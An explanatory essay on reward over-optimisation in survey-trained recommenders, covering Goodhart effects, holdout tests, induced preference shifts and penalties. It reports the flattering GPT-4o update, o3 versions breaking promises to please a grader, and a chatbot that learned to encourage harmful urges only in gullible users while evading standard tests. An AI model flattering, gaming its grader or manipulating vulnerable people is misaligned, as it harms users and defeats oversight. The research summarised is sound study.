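Weighting can't fix a model that is wrong about a whole class of videos. Suppose its predictions are 3 standard deviations too high for 1% of videos, perhaps because their titles promise useful advice and the model was trained on hardly any answers about them. These videos will make up about 99% of the top 0.1% of predictions. An ordinary video needs a score about 4.3 standard deviations above average to reach the top 0.1%, and fewer than one in 100,000 score that high. A video the model overrates needs a score only 1.3 standard deviations above average before the error is added, and about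 a tenth of them have one.

The table shows how real answers change as the platform becomes more selective, with the correlation held at 0.2. The last three columns give average real answers, in standard deviations above or below the average for ordinary videos.

| Videos shown | Share with inflated predictions | No predictions inflated | Inflated videos otherwise typical | Inflated videos really 1 SD worse |
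|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 2% | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.14 |
| Top 10% | 10% | +0.35 | +0.33 | +0.23 |
| Top 1% | 63% | +0.53 | +0.30 | −0.33 |
| Top 0.1% | 99% | +0.67 | +0.36 | −0.63 |

If the inflated videos are otherwise typical, the platform loses about half its possible gain in the bottom row but still does better than choosing at random. If they are worse than typical, real answers first improve and then fall below average while predicted answers keep rising, which is over-optimisation. Choosing the top 0.1% is not extreme for a feed that picks a few dozen items from a huge catalogue. But in most current systems the predicted answer is only one term among many, so its errors have less influence.

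The platform's usual accuracy tests could easily miss this problem, because only about 1% of past answers would be about these videos. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reviews a similar finding for language models. Reward models that reason before giving a score did better on validation tests than those that don't, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once other models were trained to get high scores from them.

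#### Fresh answers and a second model

A better test is to survey people about randomly chosen videos that the new policy has shown them, and to keep those answers out of training. If the model predicts that 90% of viewers will be satisfied but only 70% are, a survey with 200 answers is enough to reveal the gap, because its margin of error is about six points. At a response rate of 2%, the platform would have to show the survey 10,000 times to get those answers.

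But selective response could hide the gap. If satisfied viewers answer 3% of the time and others 1%, a true satisfaction rate of 70% will appear as 87.5%, making the prediction look nearly perfect. A paid panel that answers almost every question would avoid most of this bias, and at 50 cents each, 200 answers cost $100. Testing may be a better use of a panel than training, since a few hundred answers can expose a large error but can't teach a model much about individual tastes. Once the platform trains on those answers, it needs new ones for the next test.

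A separate evaluation model, like the one Google used, can make some of the same mistakes as the model it checks. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that predicting whether someone would be satisfied worked better than predicting their exact rating. They suspect this was partly because the evaluation model had learned in a similar way. If so, the test scores partly reflected similarity to the evaluation model, as well as any real improvement. The rise in real five-star answers is therefore important evidence that the policy did more than score well on a second model.

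### How far a system can push

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model, trained earlier on human preferences, in place of people. This "gold" model chose the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller models to imitate its choices, then optimised a language model against a smaller model's scores and tracked how the gold score changed.

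They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured how far the new policy had moved from the old one by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if both make the same choices with the same probabilities. Its square root, $d$, is about 1.2 for the best of 10 responses and 2.4 for the best of 1,000. The gold score followed

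$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the smaller model's errors reduce the gain. With best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they tested it at $n = 60{,}000$.

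Larger reward models and more comparisons made the problem less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller models were hardly better than guessing. Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell mainly because the policy moved towards responses unlike those the reward model had learned from, since independent noise can't explain the fall. For example, longer answers may be better in the training data, but a policy can produce answers much longer than those in the data.

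*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same pattern in methods that train no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization, and found that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. Kuaishou saw a similar rise and fall when it gave more weight to a formula based on direct preference optimization.

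Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much additional data helps, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 25%. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a system can safely use grows with $\log M$.

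This suggests that a policy trained on one panel member's 365 answers should stay closer to the old feed than one trained on the whole panel's 3.65 million. The natural logarithms of those two numbers are 5.9 and 15.1, so the larger dataset might support roughly two and a half times the divergence. This is a very rough guide, because these experiments used text and another model's preferences rather than feeds and people's answers.

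#### Staying close to the old policy

A common safeguard is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty limited the damage much as stopping training early would, but at any given KL divergence from the old policy, the gold score was no better than without it. A platform still needs real answers to find out where to stop.

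The penalty can also fail when a few errors are enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if extreme errors are common enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward by producing hugely overrated outcomes slightly more often, while staying very close to the old policy and being no more useful. If extreme errors are rare enough and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty keeps increasing usefulness. The two language reward models they tested seemed to fit this safer case, though real errors are probably not independent of quality.

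A predicted chance of satisfaction can't exceed 1, which rules out the enormous errors that this proof relies on. But Google's reward multiplies that chance by engagement, so a video that someone leaves playing for hours could still get a huge reward unless the platform caps it. Even a bounded reward doesn't prevent milder over-optimisation.

### A reward that makes everyone's feed alike

Recommenders trained on another model's scores can also over-optimise. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) tested several rewards for a language model that recommended Amazon products. When the reward was an older recommender's score, that score kept rising while accuracy fell. The model's top ten recommendations included the next product in a person's history 9% of the time, compared with 17% when the model was rewarded for recommending that product.

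Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, found part of the explanation. They split each score into the product's average score across users and the part specific to the current user. They then trained recommenders on different parts of the score and counted how many different products ranked first in the recommendations for 19,679 users of Amazon's sports section.

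| System | Different products in first place | Next product in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 840 | 4.7% |
| Trained on the full score | 169 | 4.2% |
| Same, with ten times the KL penalty | 192 | 4.3% |
| Trained on product averages only | 15 | 3.1% |
| Trained with averages subtracted | 699 | 4.3% |
| Averages subtracted and scores rescaled | 1,652 | 4.6% |

When the older recommender ranked the products itself, it put 1,356 different products in first place. Its scores therefore contained information about individual users that reinforcement learning failed to pass on. Changing the reward helped a lot, but the stronger KL penalty made little difference.

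These offline tests measured success at predicting the next product a person would review, not the person's satisfaction. A more varied set of recommendations isn't necessarily better. Subtracting averages also removes useful information about products that nearly everyone likes or dislikes, and in one test on beauty products it lowered the top-ten rate from 8.4% to 8.1%.

Still, a policy trained on survey answers could fail in the same way, since a platform has far more answers about a popular video than from any one person. Average satisfaction might even rise while feeds become more alike, as in the example where everyone got calm videos. To catch this, a platform would have to check how feeds differ between people and whether each person's answers improve.

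### When the platform asks different people

Answers can also improve because a change in the feed affects who gets the question. Kuaishou asks about a video only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of it. Suppose 100 people see each of two videos. Everyone watches the first long enough to get the question, and 60 are satisfied. The second satisfies 50, but 40 of the other 50 swipe it away before the question appears. If everyone who gets the question answers honestly, the first video scores 60% and the second scores 83% (50 out of 60).

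Even when every prediction is correct, a policy rewarded for the share of satisfied answers would favour videos that unhappy viewers abandon quickly, because those viewers leave before they are surveyed. The platform could choose which viewers to ask before the video starts and count an early swipe as a response, although a swipe doesn't always mean dislike. For a daily question, it should choose the day and time in advance, so that a bad session can't prevent the question from being asked.

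### ChatGPT's flattering update

People's honest answers can also be a poor guide to what is good for them. In April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the chatbot noticeably more flattering. The chatbot also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began restoring an older version three days later. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

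OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its models on a mixture of rewards, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The thumbs data probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable responses.

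Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest response gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from the thumbs, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs count for $w$ times as much as the main reward, the flattering response wins when

$$0.6 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.5w,$$

which is true for any $w$ above 0.5. The thumbs data could be perfectly accurate about which response people liked. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs from that of the other changes, which also involved ChatGPT's memory and fresher data, so it's unclear how much the thumbs contributed.

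OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings and product usage, so the trial was prone to miss much the same problems as the new reward. None of the tests measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

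The company has since promised to test for flattery and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

#### What applies to feeds

A recommender trained on quick ratings could make a similar mistake by favoring posts that tell people they are right, which may be the closest thing to flattery in a feed. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted Twitter feeds by what people said they wanted, the feeds were less angry and hostile overall but also contained fewer tweets from political opponents.

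A chatbot can write a flattering response for anyone at any time. A recommender is more limited because it usually has to choose from what people have already posted, although creators may learn to make what the ranking rewards. OpenAI recognised its chatbot's flattery within days, but a tester would find it much harder to notice that millions of different feeds had become slightly more agreeable.

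Stray's daily question should be more reliable than a thumbs button because people have had some time to think before they answer, and panel members answer whether or not they feel strongly. But someone can still be pleased at the end of the day with a feed that confirmed a false belief.

Recommenders built on advanced language models may also adapt their behavior to what they have learned about how they are graded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training and trained them on invented documents about what their grader rewarded. A late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, but 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40%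 and 24%.

### Asking the question in several ways

A platform can make its reward harder to exploit by asking several questions, such as whether people enjoyed their feed, whether the time was well spent and whether they learned anything. If each answer has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error in the average of $k$ answers has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

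If the answers to different questions have a correlation of 0.6, averaging four of them reduces the variance by 30% compared with a single answer, and no number of questions could reduce it by more than 40%. If flattery makes people answer every question more favourably, asking more questions won't remove that effect.

If a platform averages all the survey answers into one reward, a large rise in enjoyment scores can hide a smaller fall in scores for time well spent. It may help more to train on some questions and use the others only for testing. A policy trained on "Did you enjoy your feed today?" might improve those answers while answers to "Was your time here well spent?" get worse. The platform could also ask about Tuesday's feed on Wednesday, when the mood of the moment has passed, though people may have forgotten most of it.

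### Comparing people over a year

Some harms develop too slowly to show up in a survey about today. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a Knight-Georgetown Institute report to which Stray contributed, recommends that platforms keep a randomly chosen group of users on an unchanged version of the product for at least 12 months, and start a new group each year. The platform would compare this holdout group with other users on how many still visit, what they say in surveys and interviews, and measures of harms or benefits such as well-being. The holdout group would receive only changes meant to prevent direct and immediate harm without raising engagement or revenue.

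A short test can give the opposite result from a long one. When Facebook removed quality scores from some people's feeds, those people saw more posts after a month but were less active after two years. If the company had looked only at the first month, it could have concluded that the quality scores were making its product worse.

Long comparisons have to account for people who leave. Suppose each group starts with 10,000 people. After a year, 8,000 remain in the holdout group, which kept the old feed, and 60% of them are satisfied. In the group with the new feed, 6,500 remain and 70% of them are satisfied. The new feed scores ten points higher in the survey but has fewer satisfied users, 4,550 compared with 4,800. Moehring and colleagues' combination of surveys and retention would reveal this difference, though some people who left may be better off without the app.

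The groups also need to be large. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in a survey answer, the formula used for daily ratings requires

$$\frac{16}{0.05^2} = 6{,}400$$

answers in each group. At a 2% response rate, the platform would have to ask 320,000 people in each, whereas a panel in which nearly everyone answers would need little more than 6,400.

A platform could make its new feed look good by neglecting the old one. If it stopped retraining the models that choose posts for the holdout group, those people's feeds would get worse and the new feed would seem to be improving. Moehring and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to examine both systems and who is in each group, and they want platforms to publish the overall results.

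A comparison with last year's product also includes the effects of every other change the platform has made, from new buttons to better spam filters. To test a policy trained on survey answers, the platform would need another group that gets every other change but not the policy. Keeping both groups for a year would be slow and costly, but in the meantime the platform could use the fresh surveys to stop a policy whose predictions are clearly failing.

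## Changing the person to change the answer

A recommender can get more favourable answers from a person by finding posts that suit them better, or by changing the person so that the posts it already has suit them better. An induced preference shift is a change in what someone wants or approves of that the recommendations caused. Premise 7 fails if training favours such shifts merely because they make people easier to please.

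Four conditions would lead a system to do this:

1. Recommendations change what people like, or how they answer.
2. The reward counts later answers, so that a change made today can raise the reward next month.
3. Training can discover which recommendations cause a profitable change.
4. Nothing in the reward makes such a change costly.

In Stray's proposal, the reward is the user's answer, so a 5 counts the same however it came about. The fourth condition therefore holds unless the platform adds a penalty, but the other three need evidence.

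### A taste worth narrowing

Suppose Emil enjoys many kinds of videos, including some true crime. The platform has thousands of true crime videos, so it could please him every night if he wanted to watch almost nothing else.

| Emil's tastes | Feed | Answer tonight | Tastes tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Varied | 4.0 | Broad |
| Broad | Only true crime | 3.6 | Narrow |
| Narrow | Varied | 3.2 | Broad |
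| Narrow | Only true crime | 4.7 | Narrow |

A system that looks one day ahead shows him the varied feed on Monday, because 4.0 beats 3.6, and again on Tuesday, for a total of 8.0. A policy that plans for both days shows him only true crime and collects 3.6 + 4.7 = 8.3. With discounting, the second plan wins when

$$3.6 + 4.7\gamma > 4.0 + 4.0\gamma,$$

which is true for any $\gamma$ above about 0.57.

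Emil answers honestly on both evenings. But judged by his tastes on Monday, Tuesday's feed is worth only 3.6 and the two days together are worth 7.2, less than the 8.0 he would have had otherwise.

The calculation has the same form as the one for Dana, who got tired of chess. In both cases the policy lowers today's answer to raise tomorrow's. The platform's data show only that certain feeds tend to precede certain answers, not whether the person got bored or their taste changed.

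Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define this precisely in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They imagine training the same system in a world where recommendations don't affect later preferences. The real policy exploits "user tampering" if it ever chooses differently from the imaginary one. Emil's Monday feed meets the definition. So does Dana's mixed feed, if boredom with chess counts as a change in her interests. The definition can therefore be used to identify a policy that relies on changing people, but not to judge whether the change is bad for them.

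### How far recommendations move people

The best-tested effect is that displayed ratings change the ratings people give. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people saw a predicted rating for a film, TV programme, song or joke and then gave their own. The researchers had raised or lowered some of the predictions, and each star of change moved people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. This happened even when people had only just watched or heard the item, so fading memory can't be the whole explanation. In another study, people sampled songs and said how much they would pay for them. An extra star on the displayed rating raised their offers by almost 20%.

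If the daily question worked the same way, a platform could tell panel members "We expect you to give today's feed 4.5 stars" instead of 3.5, and their answers would rise by about 0.35 stars without any change to the posts. By comparison, replacing one of 100 posts with one a full point better raises the day's answer by only 0.01. If a policy could choose the message, training would strongly push it toward the highest number. Showing predictions also makes a model look more accurate than it is, because a prediction that is one star too high raises the answer by about 0.35 stars and so appears to be off by only 0.65.

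The easy remedy is to hide the prediction. Adomavicius and colleagues tested seven ways of displaying it. None removed the effect, although graphical displays weakened it. Lists of top recommendations without ratings produced no detectable shift, and most feeds are closer to such lists. It's also doubtful that the displayed number changes people's taste rather than just their ratings. According to the review, little research has examined whether the effect lasts even a day.

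*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a longer field experiment on MovieLens. For each member, the researchers took the 750 unseen films that MovieLens ranked highest and randomly divided them into three groups of 250. MovieLens could recommend films from the first group, only asked members about films from the second, and did neither for the third. The analysis covers 1,006 members over about six months.

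Recommending a film made members more likely to watch it. They watched about 3.2% of the films recommended to them, compared with about 1.4% of comparable films they were only asked about and 1.2% of those they were neither recommended nor asked about.

The effect on what members expected to think of a film was much weaker. They predicted their own ratings before and after a recommendation, and on average the recommendation didn't bring their predictions closer to MovieLens's. It did so only when members were unsure, and even for the least certain, the estimates imply that the gap closed by only about 0.05 stars. The true effect may be larger, because a member whose expectations rose a lot might have watched the film and so dropped out of the comparison.

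Some of this movement was ordinary learning. Recommendations made members much more likely to open a film's page, where they could read the synopsis or watch the trailer. Someone who expects more of a film after seeing the trailer has learned about the film, but their taste hasn't changed. The researchers also found that watching a film made members more certain about similar films, but getting a recommendation did not.

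So the first condition holds in a weak form, since recommendations affect ratings within minutes and sometimes affect expectations. Neither set of experiments measured whether months of recommendations change what people enjoy. They probably do sometimes, since people's tastes in music and food change with what they're used to. But a policy benefits from changing tastes only if the change is large and lasting enough to outweigh the lower answers users give at first.

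### Policies that learned to change simulated people

Training a system on real people to see whether it changes them would raise ethical problems, so researchers have mostly used simulated users. The designer of a simulation decides how recommendations change these users, and the experiment tests whether the system learns to use those effects.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance each for centrist and right-wing posts. Some studies suggest that exposure to the other side can make people more partisan, so the simulation includes a simple version of this effect. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking left-wing posts rises, up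 to 75%. The recommender receives a reward of one point per click.

They trained the recommender by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of every choice in every situation. With left-wing users, the trained recommender tested centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked, and in the second half mostly left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the opposite with right-wing users. Centrists got centrist posts throughout, because the simulation had no way to polarise them.

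The policy polarised people early because it then had enough recommendations left to make up for the clicks it lost by doing so. Showing the "strong left" user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 expected clicks. If that post raises the chance of a left-wing click by a tenth, for example, from 0.40 to 0.44, each later left-wing post gains 0.04 expected clicks, and eight of them make up the loss. Showing the right-wing post therefore increases total clicks when 20 recommendations remain, but not when only five do.

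But polarising users barely increased the reward. A crude alternative, which picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept recommending the most clicked one, got similar rewards (though its random choices must have polarised some users too). Repeated training runs still converged on the polarising policy. A platform therefore can't assume that a system will leave users' views unchanged just because changing them adds little reward.

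#### When the score is how well the feed fits

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that a reward based on satisfaction would be safer than one based on clicks. The paper calls its reward engagement but calculates it from how well an item fits the user's tastes at that moment. The reward is $x_t \cdot u_t$, where $u_t$ describes the user's tastes at step $t$ and $x_t$ describes the item the user picks, and it is large when the two match. An honest and perfectly accurate survey answer would measure the same thing.

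The simulated users gradually adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy, an idea the researchers adapted from economics. The researchers also made users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so that a recommender could serve them better. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning moved almost all users towards one of these sets of tastes and earned a total reward of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for a ranker that looked only one step ahead. But when the researchers scored the same choices by the tastes users had started with, the reinforcement learning recommender got −0.08 and the one-step ranker 1.99.

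The one-step ranker pushed tastes in the same direction, but less, even though it had no incentive to plan a shift. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive, and that real systems need not have this property.

#### A short horizon that wasn't

Training the system to optimize only for the next answer can fail to remove the second condition, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They used a small game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point at the next step. With $\gamma = 0$, a program should always defect, and programs trained in the ordinary way nearly always did.

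The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies of the program at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large groups of programs often learned to cooperate, although each one was still training only for its immediate reward. Programs that had been cooperating scored higher when the outer loop compared them, so more copies of them survived.

They also built a toy news recommender in which seeing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, and users gradually leave if the articles don't interest them. The recommender was rewarded for predicting clicks accurately. With the outer loop, it became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. Among recommenders below about 60% accuracy, however, those with the outer loop changed users less than ordinary ones did.

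Companies do something similar by hand when they run several versions of a ranker for two months and keep the one with the best results. Even if each version optimizes only one day ahead, one that happens to make people easier to please will get higher answers from its users at the end of the test, and the company will choose it.

### A chatbot that picked out the vulnerable

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a related test on a small chatbot. The chatbot had already had safety training, and they trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

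In one setting, users considering something harmful, such as taking up smoking, asked the chatbot for advice. In the simulation, those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. As in Emil's example, the first reply changes what the person does and the next one earns the reward. The researchers call this part of the set-up unrealistic.

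In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as drug use or violence. At first, all the users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging these urges, and it began doing so within a few rounds of training. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward encouragement, and gave those users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encouraged only them, while giving the other 98% proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected no difference from the original model.

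Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding conventional safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training often helped. But in a setting where the chatbot's booking tool had failed, this filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that it had booked a ticket, and the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

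These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training over up to ten steps was too unstable to show much. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about slow changes in taste, but more about who gets hurt. On a panel of 10,000 people, 2% would be 200 members, and the feeds could harm those 200 people even while the panel's average looked excellent.

Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can't target that person's weaknesses. A member of Stray's panel would lack this protection, because the system would have a long record of their behaviour and would train on their answers.

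### What is known about real feeds

None of these studies shows a deployed feed changing people's tastes to raise its reward. The recommender simulations and the chatbot experiment used artificial users, and the experiments on ratings and films involved real people but no policy trained to influence them. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of unwanted influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". The flattering ChatGPT update is the closest real case, but it shows at most that ratings rewarded agreeable replies, not that the model changed people so they would give better ratings later.

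Ordinary live tests are poorly suited to detecting such an effect. In Google's test of a satisfaction reward, for example, every measure could improve either because the policy served people's tastes or because it changed them. In Emil's case, the new policy would score 8.3 in a two-day test and the old one 8.0, so the company would launch the new policy.

A shortage of data might protect people for a while, because a policy can learn the effect of months of narrow feeds only if some users have had them. But regular answers from a panel, which would help a platform learn what suits people over months, would also help it learn what makes them easier to please. Suppose a month of narrow feeds raises people's later ratings by 0.1 stars. If half of a 1,000-member panel gets those feeds, and ratings vary from day to day as in the earlier examples, two or three days of answers before the month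 and as many after it would be enough to detect the difference.

### Which changes are wrongful

A recommender that never changed anyone's preferences would be a poor one. Three cases show how much the changes can differ:

- A listener who finds string quartets dull asks for help to enjoy them. For three months the feed mixes in easy pieces and short explanations, and by the end the listener loves them.
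- A feed is dull for ten days, so that an ordinary feed feels like a treat afterwards. If each dull day costs one star and each ordinary day then gets 0.2 stars more, the policy comes out ahead after 50 ordinary days, as long as the effect lasts.
- A feed spends weeks convincing someone that a rival group has cheated people like them. It then shows the group's humiliation night after night, and the person rates those evenings 5 out of 5.

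All three changes raise later answers. Most people would welcome the first and object to the others, but it's hard to find a rule that makes this distinction and that a platform could apply. The table compares four candidate rules.

| How to judge the change | Quartets | Dull days | Grievance |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the person's earlier preferences | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| By the person's later preferences | Good | Good | Good |
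| By whether the person would have approved in advance, knowing what would happen | Good | Bad | Bad |
| By whether it would have happened without the feed | Suspect | Suspect | Suspect, unless other media would have had the same effect |

Judging a change by the person's earlier preferences protects them against manipulation, but it also rules out learning to like anything new. (The listener wanted to change, and one could count that wish among the earlier preferences, but then the rule is close to asking for approval.) Judging by later preferences permits any change that is thorough enough, including the grievance, because the person now believes that the feed showed them the truth.

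Comparison with a world without the feed avoids choosing between the two selves, but there is no obvious baseline. The person might have watched television, talked to friends or used another app, all of which also shape people. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as a stand-in for having no recommender, which they acknowledge is only an approximation. The comparison also doesn't measure whether a change is good or bad, so the quartets and the grievance count the same.

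Informed approval in advance gives the intuitive result in all three cases and seems the best of the four. It is also the hardest to measure, because people would have to foresee what having different tastes would be like, and they are bad at this. Research reviewed in Chen and colleagues' MovieLens study found that people mispredict how repeated exposure will change how much they like something. People may also refuse changes they would later be right to value. Someone might decline, in advance, to learn that their employer had been underpaying them, because they would rather not be angry. Their anger would be justified, so it also matters whether the feed changed them with accurate information or by leaving things out.

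*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes the problem by giving each version of a person a separate reward function, so the same step can be good for one version and bad for another. For example, Emil's Tuesday of true crime is worth 3.6 to the Emil with broad tastes and 4.7 to the Emil with narrow ones.

The paper compares eight natural standards for what a system should aim at when it can influence which version of a person exists. It finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. More survey answers won't solve this, because each answer comes from only one version of the person.

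### What the safeguards cost

A platform could shorten the horizon so that distant answers count for little. This would give up much of the reason for using reinforcement learning, and it may not separate good planning from bad. Emil's feed became profitable at a $\gamma$ of 0.57 when only Tuesday counted. If his narrow taste lasts, every later day brings 4.7 instead of 4.0, and the narrowing pays when

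$$3.6 + \frac{4.7\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{4.0}{1-\gamma},$$

which is true for any $\gamma$ above about 0.36. Planning starts to help Dana only above 0.43. In these examples, any horizon short enough to protect Emil's tastes is too short to spare Dana her boring days.

A short horizon also does not prevent the accidental shifts that Carroll and colleagues saw with their one-step ranker, and repeated selection among versions can undermine it. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the second problem by moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that none benefited from changes it had made itself. This worked well in their small test problems, but not in the toy news recommender.

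#### Penalising shifts

Carroll and colleagues kept the long horizon and changed the reward. They scored each item by the user's current tastes $u_t$, by the tastes $u_0$ the user started with, and by the tastes the user would have had after random recommendations:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t x_t\cdot u_t + \nu_1\, x_t\cdot u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{random}}\Big].$$

The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the other two scores count, and the researchers gave all three equal weight. For Emil, adding just the first two scores gives the varied feed 8.0 + 8.0 = 16.0 and the true crime plan 8.3 + 7.2 = 15.5, so the varied feed scores higher.

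| Simulated recommender | Score by current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty kept people much closer to the tastes they would otherwise have had. It also lowered the long-horizon policy's score, measured against current tastes, by 30%, to below that of the plain one-step ranker. A company that judged its systems by this month's answers would see only the loss. The penalty would also count against the quartets, because the researchers treat any shift in taste as suspicious unless it is on a short list of safe ones.

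A real platform can't observe tastes directly. It would have to infer them from people's choices, using an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, and then predict how those tastes would have developed under random feeds that nobody received. When the researchers used such estimates in the simulation, the unpenalised long-horizon policy got a combined score of 8.91 instead of the true 6.33, but it still ranked well below the penalised policy, at 14.87. Real people's tastes are more complicated, so estimates of them could be much worse.

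#### Ignoring gains that come from changing people

Another option is to give the system no credit for better answers that result from a preference change. Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss a version of this in which the platform models a person's preferences at the start, then rewards recommendations by the response that model predicts, regardless of how the person actually responds. Emil's Tuesday of true crime would earn 3.6 however much he now enjoyed it, so the system would gain nothing by narrowing his taste.

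This removes the incentive without penalising change. Krueger and colleagues prefer that in many cases, because people should be free to change their minds after hearing good arguments. But the model soon goes out of date. If Emil takes up gardening without any influence from his feed, the system will go on rewarding videos that suit his old interests. The platform could update the model every few months, but it can't easily tell which changes were Emil's own, and any shift its feeds had caused by accident would become part of the new baseline.

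The drawback is especially serious for a paid panel, because new answers could no longer be used as the reward, only to build the next model of the person.

#### Asking for consent

People already have to agree to terms when they join a panel, so the platform could explain then that the system will look for feeds that improve their answers over several months, and ask whether they accept that this may change what they like. Better still, members could choose how they want their tastes to change, as the listener did with quartets, and the platform could later ask them whether the change was the one they wanted.

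General consent to "a better feed" would mean little, because neither the member nor the platform knows at that point what the policy will learn to do. Consent to a particular change would mean more, but the platform would have to notice the change early enough to ask. Stray and colleagues note in their review that a control that does nothing can leave people feeling more satisfied, so members may feel in charge of their feeds when they aren't. People can also knowingly ask for things that harm them. Stray and colleagues describe someone who appears to have an eating disorder and wants dieting videos, and ask whether a platform may, or even must, refuse.

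Panel members can also consent only for themselves. If the platform trains a policy on their answers and uses it for all its users, millions of people will face the risk without having been asked.
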